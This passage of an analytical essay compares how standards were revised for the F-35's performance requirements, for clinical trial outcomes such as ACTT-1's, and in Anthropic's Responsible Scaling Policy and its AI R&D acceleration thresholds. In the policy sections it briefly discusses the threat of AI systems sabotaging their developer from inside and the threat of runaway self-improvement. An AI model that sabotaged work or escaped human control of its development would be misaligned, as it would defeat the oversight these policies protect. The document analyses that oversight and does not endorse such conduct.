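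This is a stronger argument than consistency because it links the number to its purpose. An outsider can check it by asking how the Marines launch their aircraft and how much deck that leaves. The department also admitted that meeting the old limit would have required more engine thrust or a much lighter aircraft, at excessive cost. The cost explains why the limit was changed, but it doesn't make the first reason less true. It would help to know when the Marines gave up four-aircraft launches. If they did so years before the revision, the difficulty of meeting the limit probably prompted it.

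The published estimates do not fit this account well. The tables for 2011 and 2012 both give the F-35B a take-off distance of 544 feet, which would have met the old limit without any extra thrust. The most likely explanation is that the figure was out of date. The 2011 table is unreliable elsewhere too, listing the F-35C's carrier approach speed as about 144.6 knots in one row and under 140 in another. At the end of 2014 the Department of Defense estimated the F-35B's take-off distance at 569 feet, which is 19 feet over the old limit and 31 feet under the new one.

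Anyone with the two limits can work that out, but nobody can do the same for the F-35A's range. The department also writes the two requirements differently. The take-off entry specifies two 1,000-pound bombs, two missiles, a tropical day at sea level, a wind of 10 knots over the deck, and enough fuel for a combat radius of 450 miles. Changing any of these conditions would make it easier or harder to take off in 600 feet, but it would also change the text of the requirement. The entry for the F-35A's combat radius is just a number, so it stayed the same when the council changed the assumed speed and altitude. A reader who compares the 2011 and 2012 reports therefore sees an aircraft that gained 19 miles against a fixed standard.

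### Turning and acceleration

The third revision adjusted the standard to match how the aircraft had performed. In *F-35 JSF*, its 2012 review of the programme, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported that the programme intended to change two of the F-35A's performance specifications. It would lower the sustained turn requirement, the tightest turn the aircraft must hold without losing speed or height, from 5.3 to 4.6 g. It would also add 8 seconds to the time allowed for accelerating from 0.8 to 1.2 times the speed of sound. The office attributed both changes to evaluations of the aircraft's performance and handling.

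In a level turn at n times the force of gravity, an aircraft flying at speed V changes direction at a rate of

ω = g√(n² − 1)/V

Going from 5.3 to 4.6 g at the same speed lowers the turn rate by about 14 percent, so a full circle takes about 16 percent longer. A pilot trying to get behind an opponent or avoid a missile could notice the difference. The Air Force would have to judge how much it matters for a stealth aircraft that is supposed to shoot from a distance, and DOT&E recorded no argument that 4.6 g was enough for the mission. If a specification is changed to match measured performance, the aircraft that were measured can no longer fail it, but it can still be used to identify later aircraft that perform worse.

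The proposal gave the old and new figures for the turn and the exact increase in acceleration time, so an Air Force officer who thought 5.3 g essential could see which change to object to. But neither specification is among the key performance parameters in the unclassified acquisition tables, so the department could report that the F-35 met all its key parameters while the programme was lowering the standard for how well the aircraft turned.

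### Requirements compared with demonstrated performance

All the radii above are estimates. The acquisition reports have a separate column for demonstrated performance, and at the end of 2014 every entry there for the F-35's key parameters, including range and take-off distance, still read "TBD" (to be determined). The Department of Defense planned to fill in the column once Block 3F, the full-capability version of the aircraft, was ready, and expected to release it in August 2017. So when officials declared in 2012 that the F-35A met its range requirement, they were comparing an estimate with the threshold. No one had yet demonstrated the range in the sense the reports use. The estimate could still get worse. In November 2012 DOT&E put the F-35A's weight within 273 pounds, or about 1 percent, of the maximum at which it could still perform as the contract required.

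Other published figures do not fill the gap. In April 2013, a briefing on the CF-35, the version planned for Canada, claimed a mission radius of more than 700 miles, nearly 100 more than the Pentagon's latest estimate for the F-35A. The passage quoted in the *CF-35 Lightning II Brief 15 April 2013* thread does not give the speed, altitude or reserves behind that number. Australian defence officials told their parliament's committee that the F-35A's range was about 30 percent greater than that of the F-18 it would replace, but did not describe the flight either. The Strategist's *Projecting power with the F-35 (part 1)* gives the F-35A's combat radius as 1,093 km, or 590 nautical miles, which is the minimum the Pentagon had required and so is not evidence of what the aircraft can do.

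## Clinical trials: an outcome changed openly, and outcomes switched without notice

The Pentagon's council revised the F-35A's assumed flight after the programme had reported that the aircraft was six miles short of its requirement. Medical researchers have a rule, called preregistration, meant to prevent changes to the criteria after results are known. Before a clinical trial starts, they name its primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and enter it in a public register with a date. Most trials also have secondary outcomes, which add detail but are not used to make that judgement.

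Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the ones named in advance. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) defines it to include dropping a registered primary outcome, adding a new one, exchanging a primary outcome for a secondary one, or changing when researchers measure a primary outcome.

### Why the choice has to come first

A trial compares two groups of patients, and the groups will differ a little even if the drug does nothing. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive on any single outcome. If researchers measure n independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is

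1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false positive is about 10 percent for two outcomes, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten. Half of the false positives would make the drug look harmful, and a company would be unlikely to advertise those. But even counting only those that favor the drug, a useless drug has a 22 percent chance of at least one false positive in ten outcomes (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

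Real outcomes overlap. For example, a patient who leaves hospital sooner also tends to need oxygen for fewer days. This overlap makes the true figure lower than the formula gives, though still above 5 percent. More seriously, readers can't make any such correction unless they know how many outcomes the researchers looked at. A paper that reports one significant result looks the same whether that was the only outcome tested or the best of ten.

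### ACTT-1: from a snapshot on day 15 to time to recovery

In February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in adults in hospital with COVID-19. Researchers randomly assigned 1,062 patients in ten countries to remdesivir or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which.

The original primary outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-category scale from 1 (at home, with no limits on activities) to 8 (dead). It was replaced by time to recovery, the number of days until a patient first reached one of the three best categories. Patients in those categories had gone home or were in hospital only to avoid infecting others.

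The trial's statisticians proposed the change on 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled. The statisticians did not know who was receiving remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. NIAID finalized the change on 2 April. The trial's independent monitoring board reviewed the efficacy results on 27 April.

Evidence from outside the trial prompted the change. Doctors knew little about the course of COVID-19 when NIAID designed ACTT-1, and later reports suggested that the illness lasted longer than expected, so a single assessment on day 15 might be too early to detect a benefit.

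Each outcome misses a difference that the other records. Suppose two patients are both on a ventilator on day 15, and one recovers on day 18 and the other on day 27. The day-15 assessment scores them equally, while time to recovery separates them. Now suppose one patient dies on day 10 and another is still on a ventilator four weeks after enrolling. The day-15 assessment gives the first a worse score, but time to recovery counts both as not recovered. NIAID's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) treats a death as an infinitely long recovery. The new criterion therefore suited a long illness better but gave no extra weight to death.

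The plan also sets out how to turn recovery times into a verdict. The statisticians go through every day on which somebody recovered. If 60 of the 100 patients who were still ill that day were on remdesivir, and 5 patients recovered, then 3 of the 5 should be remdesivir patients if the drug does nothing. The statisticians add up the differences between the observed number (O) and the expected number (E) over all the days, keeping milder and severe cases separate, and divide by the square root of the summed variances (V):

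Z = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV

In a trial with a single analysis, a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 percent level.

The register shows that the original outcome was less settled than the investigators' account suggests. That account starts from the eight-category scale, but the register entry of 20 February had a seven-point scale, according to the systematic review *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*. The eight-point version, which split a group of hospital patients in two, replaced it on 20 March. *20 0006 ACTT*, from the participating hospital Cedars-Sinai, also describes the seven-point scale. It calls day-15 status on that scale the "default primary endpoint" and says that a pilot study of the first 100 patients was to determine the primary objective.

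NIAID had thus expected from the start that it might choose another outcome, which makes the change less surprising but also means that the baseline was provisional. The statisticians made their proposal before the pilot group was complete. Choosing the outcome from the first 100 patients' results would have been harder to defend, especially if anyone had split those results by treatment.

### The same verdict on both outcomes

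The preliminary results, published in May 2020, favoured remdesivir on both outcomes. Half the remdesivir patients had recovered by day 11 and half the placebo patients by day 15, and the rate of recovery was 1.32 times as high with remdesivir (95 percent confidence interval 1.12 to 1.55). On the original outcome, patients on remdesivir had 1.50 times the odds of being in a better category on day 15 (1.18 to 1.91). The final figures were almost the same. *Remdesivir in COVID-19*, a 2026 review, gives median recovery times of 10 and 15 days and odds of improvement again 1.5 times as high.

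This is double scoring, and the trial would have succeeded under either criterion. Day 15 turned out not to be too early, although nobody could have known that in March.

The evidence on deaths was weaker. *Remdesivir for the treatment of Covid-19*, the trial's final report, put mortality by day 29 at 11.4 percent with remdesivir and 15.2 percent with placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.03. Since the interval includes 1, which would mean equal death rates, the trial did not establish that remdesivir saves lives. Neither the old nor the new primary outcome was mortality alone, so the change did not turn a failure on deaths into a success.

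### Objections to the change

Wiki Journal Club's *ACTT 1*, a wiki summary of the trial, lists the new outcome under "Criticisms", though it also notes that the statisticians were blind to treatment. Suspicion is understandable, because the trial replaced its main criterion a month after it started, and employees of Gilead Sciences, which supplied the remdesivir, took part in discussions about the protocol.

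The investigators replied that such changes are uncommon for well-understood diseases but may be necessary for a new one. They stressed that the people who proposed the change had seen no results, that the old outcome became the key secondary outcome, and that the results for both were statistically significant. They added that NIAID made all the final decisions about the design.

That answers the main point well, but it depends on trusting the investigators about what the statisticians had seen. An outsider can check that the proposal came five weeks before the board's review, but not what data anyone had seen by then. Because doctors and patients were blinded, a leak is less likely.

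A trial's result can be misleading even when the reason for changing its outcome comes from outside the trial. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider trials whose investigators analysed the old outcome at least once before changing it. A trial that stops early for success does so when results on the old outcome are unusually good. If the two outcomes are correlated, results on the new one will tend to look good then too, even if the drug has no effect on it.

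Yarahmadi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on ACTT-1, show how to correct for this by raising the threshold. In their simulated example, loosely based on that trial, the investigators analyse the old outcome three times, then stop and switch to time to recovery. With a correlation of 0.715 between the two test statistics, the new outcome has to reach a Z of 2.09 instead of 1.96. ACTT-1 itself avoided this problem because the change came before the efficacy review.

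Some later decisions in ACTT-1 were not blind. NIAID issued version 3.0 of its analysis plan on 29 May, a month after it had announced the first results. The new version added exploratory subgroups and checks on placebo patients who had since received remdesivir. It listed no change to either of the two main outcomes. NIAID disclosed in the plan that this version was written after the results came out, and included a list of changes at the end. Readers can therefore give less weight to a striking result in one of the added subgroups.

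### How COMPare matched outcomes one by one

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined how often researchers changed outcomes without telling anyone. They checked all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they named in advance, and declare and explain any change they made after the trial began.

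For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol from before the trial began, or a later one with a log of changes. Only 29 trials had a public protocol that showed the original outcomes. For the rest, the researcher used the trial's register entry. If someone had edited the entry after the trial began, the researcher recovered the last version from before then. The researcher then listed every outcome and searched the paper and its appendices for each one, allowing for differences in wording. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it in full. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

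COMPare counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it. ACTT-1's new primary outcome would have passed.

The 67 trials had named 97 primary outcomes in advance. The papers reported 74 of them correctly and 4 in some other role, and left out 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. Meanwhile they added 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial. Authors declared only about 14 percent of the outcomes they added. (An earlier tally of 354 missing and 357 silently added outcomes also circulates, for instance in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.)

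Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 percent) had at least one discrepancy. That figure may overstate the problem, since a single missing secondary outcome was enough to count. The 13 trials (19 percent) that left out at least one primary outcome are a better guide to how many conclusions were in doubt. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge why authors had switched outcomes or whether a correct report would have changed a trial's conclusion.

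Other research suggests that results influence what authors publish. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review that found eight studies of the question. Switching had favoured statistically significant outcomes in about half the trials concerned, and in many others nobody could tell because the authors had not released the results they left out. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. This pattern would be expected if authors chose outcomes after seeing the data, but it does not prove that any particular author did so.

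### What the journals and authors replied

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. *Annals* and the *BMJ* published all seven of theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial.

The *New England Journal*, which later published ACTT-1, said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration and protocol. This was more plausible for the *New England Journal* than for the other four journals, since 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol. But the comparison can take up to seven hours, and few readers will spend that long. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of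 new outcomes the papers added.

Editors at *Annals* argued that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". ACTT-1 supports their first point. However, CONSORT does not forbid changes, and in *Annals* trials the authors declared only 6 percent of the outcomes they added.

The editors also called register entries vague and outdated, with some justification. For one *Annals* trial, COMPare found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period. The journal should tell readers that the trial never had a single baseline, rather than ignore the discrepancy.

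Two different criteria can easily be mistaken for one. COMPare listed an outcome as missing from a hepatitis C paper, the level of virus at "week 4", but the *New England Journal* insisted that the paper had reported it. The researchers had promised a measurement four weeks after treatment ended, and the paper gave the one from the fourth week of treatment. A patient could be clear of the virus at the earlier date and have it again at the later one.

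The trials' authors replied mostly in *The Lancet*, which printed their answers next to the letters and took no position. Goldacre and colleagues thought most of these answers contained further misunderstandings of what correct reporting requires. Goldacre's group was a party to the argument, but it had published its coding sheets so that anyone could contest them, and feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies. The group also added two outcomes to its own study after writing the protocol, and declared both.

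### Undisclosed changes in recent trials

Undisclosed changes remain common. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) examined 51 trials with at least one substantive change to their outcomes. In 46 of them (90 percent), the researchers disclosed the change in neither the register nor the paper. Researchers disclosed it in the register for two trials and in the paper for three, and they mostly described the circumstances, such as the pandemic, without saying why the new outcome was the right one. The 90 percent covers only sleep disorder trials that changed an outcome, so it does not show how many trials overall change outcomes without disclosing it.

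The timing of the changes is more troubling, because researchers registered the change while still enrolling patients in only one of the 51 trials. In 31 they registered it after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and in 19 after they had published. Some may have decided earlier and been slow to update the entry, but outsiders can't tell from the register.

A late edit can also hide the change from anyone who looks only at the current entry. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) compared the first and last register entries of 122 drug trials, and the last entry with the published paper. The primary outcome changed in 71 percent of trials between the first entry and the last, but in only 7 percent between the last entry and the paper. Someone who compared the papers only with the latest entries would have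 missed most of the changes, some of which may have been as sound as ACTT-1's.

Other trials have no early registry entry to compare with the published outcomes. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, of which only 13 were registered in advance. Four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

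### What an outsider needs in order to check a change

The change of outcome in ACTT-1 is easy to examine because the register kept dated versions of the old outcome, the statisticians proposed the new one before they had seen results, and the investigators reported both outcomes. An evaluator of AI systems could do all three.

Each of these addresses a different doubt. If a trial has no public entry from before it started, as with most of the knee trials, an outsider may not discover that the outcome has changed. If the change appears only after the data are in, as in nearly all the sleep trials, an outsider can see it but cannot rule out that the results prompted it. If the paper omits the old outcome, as happened with 19 primary outcomes in COMPare's sample, nobody outside the trial can work out whether it succeeded on that outcome.

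Reporting both outcomes is the most useful of the three when the others are in doubt, because it requires the least trust. If one of ACTT-1's statisticians turned out to have seen some early results, the case for the new outcome would be weaker, but remdesivir would still have shown a benefit on the old one. If the old outcome, measured at day 15, had shown no benefit, the blind and well-documented decision of March 2020 would have cleared the investigators of choosing the new outcome because it favored the drug, but doctors would still have had to decide which outcome mattered more to their patients.

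## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In the remdesivir trial, an independent board reviewed the results and a public register preserved the original outcome measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has more control over its own test. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy defines which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. Anthropic also tests the models and decides whether any of them has reached a threshold. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and all of them are still online with their dates, so outsiders can compare the clauses.

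### The original promise

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version of the policy worked. Anthropic defined ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 models were at ASL-2. A model at ASL-3, such as one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

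Because of that promise, each verdict on whether a model had reached a threshold determined whether Anthropic could carry on without the next set of safeguards. The promise remained in the first three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

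Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision, in most cases with a reason. These are the changes that mattered most for verdicts:

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | Every six months | Teams were testing often instead of testing well | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
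| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and adapt unaided needs ASL-3 | It needs further tests | This ability, at the level first set, does not call for ASL-3 | As above |
| 2.0 | Tests fixed in advance | A written case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict | As above |
| 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | Define tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
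| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | It excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | The main dangers at ASL-3 do not depend on theft by staff | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | A lone pause could leave less careful companies in front | Claude Mythos Preview, in early April |
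| 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | AI research threshold open to two readings | It refers to the pace of progress, not staff productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Claude Mythos Preview, at about the same time |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that only offsets a slowdown counts | It does not count | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration | Cut-off date for the August risk assessment, a week later |

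### Missed requirements and the 2024 revision

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it admitted on its updates page that it had failed to meet the first version's requirements in a few places. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency.

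The new version doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed margin, relaxing two requirements Anthropic had just failed to meet. Anthropic had fair reasons. The three-day delay probably endangered nobody, and Anthropic had used the time to improve the tests. Nobody knew how to predict the margin with confidence. But a three-day delay justifies only a few days' leeway, and the new version added three months. The longer interval is justified only if testing less often produces better tests, and the change log contains no figures to support that.

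Under version 1.0's autonomy threshold, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same model would reach only a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner. Anthropic explained that it was still working out the threat when it set the first threshold. The log records no model that had reached the old threshold, so the revision probably came before it could change a verdict.

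Anthropic had already replaced the tasks it used to test autonomy. The first policy named placeholder tasks, and Anthropic thought its substitutes were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It acknowledged that, on one reading, it should have updated the policy when it changed the tasks.

The move from fixed tests to a written case has had the longest-lasting effect. Fixed tests go out of date and can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, but anyone with access can run an old test on a new model and get the verdict the old rule would have given. A written case depends on judgement, so two careful people can disagree about the same evidence. This has made double scoring, or judging a model under both the old and new rules, difficult even for Anthropic since October 2024.

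### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. According to NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, the protections were a precaution, because Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had changed two rules about ASL-3 in the eight weeks before the launch.

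In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out on launch day that these tests did not exist. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, which was correct but did not address the missing tests.

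Anthropic had dropped the commitment in version 2.1. The log inside the policy now records the removal and the reason for it. The entry on the updates page mentions only the replacement, a new commitment to review thresholds, so a reader who relied on that page would not have known about the removal. Obsolete found it in a marked-up comparison of the two texts.

The second change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before 14 May, the only insiders explicitly outside the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders with no link to a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

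The weapons threat at ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to result from a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The other threat at this level was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal a model.

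That is a reasonable argument about probabilities, though a thief who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. But it does not explain why Anthropic, having already clarified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, narrowed the list again eight days before it first had to apply the standard.

This is a clear case of specification drift, because "ASL-3 security" kept its name but covered fewer attackers on 22 May than on 13 May. The change affected the verdict only if Anthropic's defences would have failed the earlier standard, and the change log does not show whether they would have. In that case, without the revision, Anthropic would have had to improve its security first or launch without meeting its own standard.

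### Version 3.0: a promise withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. It acknowledged that earlier versions had committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other companies did. The new version separated plans Anthropic expected to carry out regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. This was an open change of commitment rather than drift, because Anthropic announced that its obligation had changed.

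Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

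Anthropic (2026) also said it rewrote the policy in response to more than two years' experience with it. It credited the old approach with prompting it to build ASL-3 safeguards and encouraging other companies to write similar frameworks. But researchers had not agreed on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had also come to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

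Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it would grade itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It would still delay a model in two situations, but only if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" one. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither rule applies if a less careful competitor is close behind.

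Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises. He argued that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments, even if the original promises were a mistake. He credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep them. He also noted that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

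The collective action argument is serious, but it was available in 2023, when Anthropic could have promised to pause only if others did the same. Anthropic instead made an unconditional promise and benefited from the trust that came with it. It gave up that promise based on a forecast that a responsible company would stop and the others would race ahead, a situation that the new policy concedes "has not yet arisen".

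### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has changed its criterion for AI research and development more often than any other. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to assess the risks. Anthropic added a threshold for this capability in version 2.0 and split it into two levels in version 2.1. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling.

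Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers asked whether AI capabilities had to improve twice as fast or researchers had to become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which fits the original phrase better. It is also harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic's updates page describes the revision as not significantly changing the substance, but the policy's change log mentions "some substantive changes" to make the threshold fit the underlying intent.

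By version 3.4 there were two ways to reach the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

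The policy illustrates what doubling means. If better algorithms and more computing power each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, or

9² = 81

and not 2 × 9 = 18. At 1.5 times the normal rate the factor would be 9^1.5 = 27.

The July revision also settled whether the threshold is met when AI tools only make up for a slowdown. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without the tools, because some other source of improvement had run out, and the tools keep it at its old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Under version 3.4 this does not count. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. This is a sensible reading of the intent,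 but it excludes a case in which the company would depend heavily on AI for its research.

The policy no longer has an entry-level threshold. Version 3.4 says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it does not include one. A model that automated all junior research work but had no further effect would have reached AI R&D-4 in 2025, but would reach neither part of the threshold today. The new policy has a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage a company's work, which was the main danger associated with AI R&D-4.

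### From task tests to surveys to measured acceleration

Anthropic publishes its verdict on each new model in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. At first Anthropic relied mainly on task tests. If a model cannot do research tasks that take an expert a few hours, it cannot replace a researcher, so a poor score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score is much less informative, because the model might be just good enough for the test or far better.

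Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the maximum on Anthropic's AI research tests in late 2025. This removed the best evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher, but did not prove that it could, because a junior researcher's job includes more than well-defined tasks. When Anthropic asked the staff who used the model most how much it helped them, the median answer was that it doubled their productivity. If version 3.0 had been in force and Anthropic had read its threshold as one for productivity, that answer alone would have suggested that the model had reached the threshold.

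On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, rather than rely on the verdict alone. Anthropic would have had to make a similar case if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so it had little to gain from a lenient verdict.

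Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, and Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 again in its first Risk Report. Anthropic reached reassuring conclusions under both versions. Comparing the two assessments is weaker than double scoring, because the second addressed a different question and relied on similar evidence.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR took the expected changes into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR still doubted the staff surveys because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before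 automating it fully.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Its overall score on a capability index had also risen much faster than the trend. With this new kind of evidence, Anthropic could look at whether its models were improving faster, which is closer to what the new threshold is about than any single task or survey.

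Later system cards give a figure for the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports Anthropic's estimates as at least 1.5 times the earlier rate for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, both below 2. Outsiders can at least follow these figures from one card to the next, which was impossible when the verdict depended on staff judgement.

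### METR's estimate of 1.9

From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic with the company's permission. In its report of 5 November, it estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that this was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. Including them moved the estimate most of the way from 1.7 to the threshold.

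METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The margin on the 1.9 estimate is too wide to settle whether the true figure is above or below 2. Some open questions suggest a lower figure. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and version 3.4 requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period. If the right baseline were 10 percent faster than METR's, 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. On the other hand, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and METR found no evidence of significant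 bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that finding. Cotra's reading is therefore plausible but not certain.

Relying on the surveys would have led to a very different answer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's overall progress had less than doubled while individual productivity rose twelvefold.

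Outsiders cannot fully redo the calculation because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

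In an amended filing for its stock market debut, Anthropic said that it might reach the threshold soon, but that it was still evaluating the data and had not identified any current model as having exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company was considering another update to the policy, to preserve human control over the development of its models. The update might not change the threshold. If it does, Anthropic would be revising a criterion after seeing a result close to the limit. It could avoid suspicion by first publishing its decision on whether any current model exceeds the threshold under the July wording.

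A verdict of "reached" would have fewer consequences than under the old policy. It would classify a model as "highly capable", so Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any Risk Report that it had significantly redacted. Such reviews have been optional so far. Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested one for the August 2026 report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* it did not. The two rules on delay would also apply to a "highly capable" model. The verdict alone would not stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything.

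### The pause of November 2026

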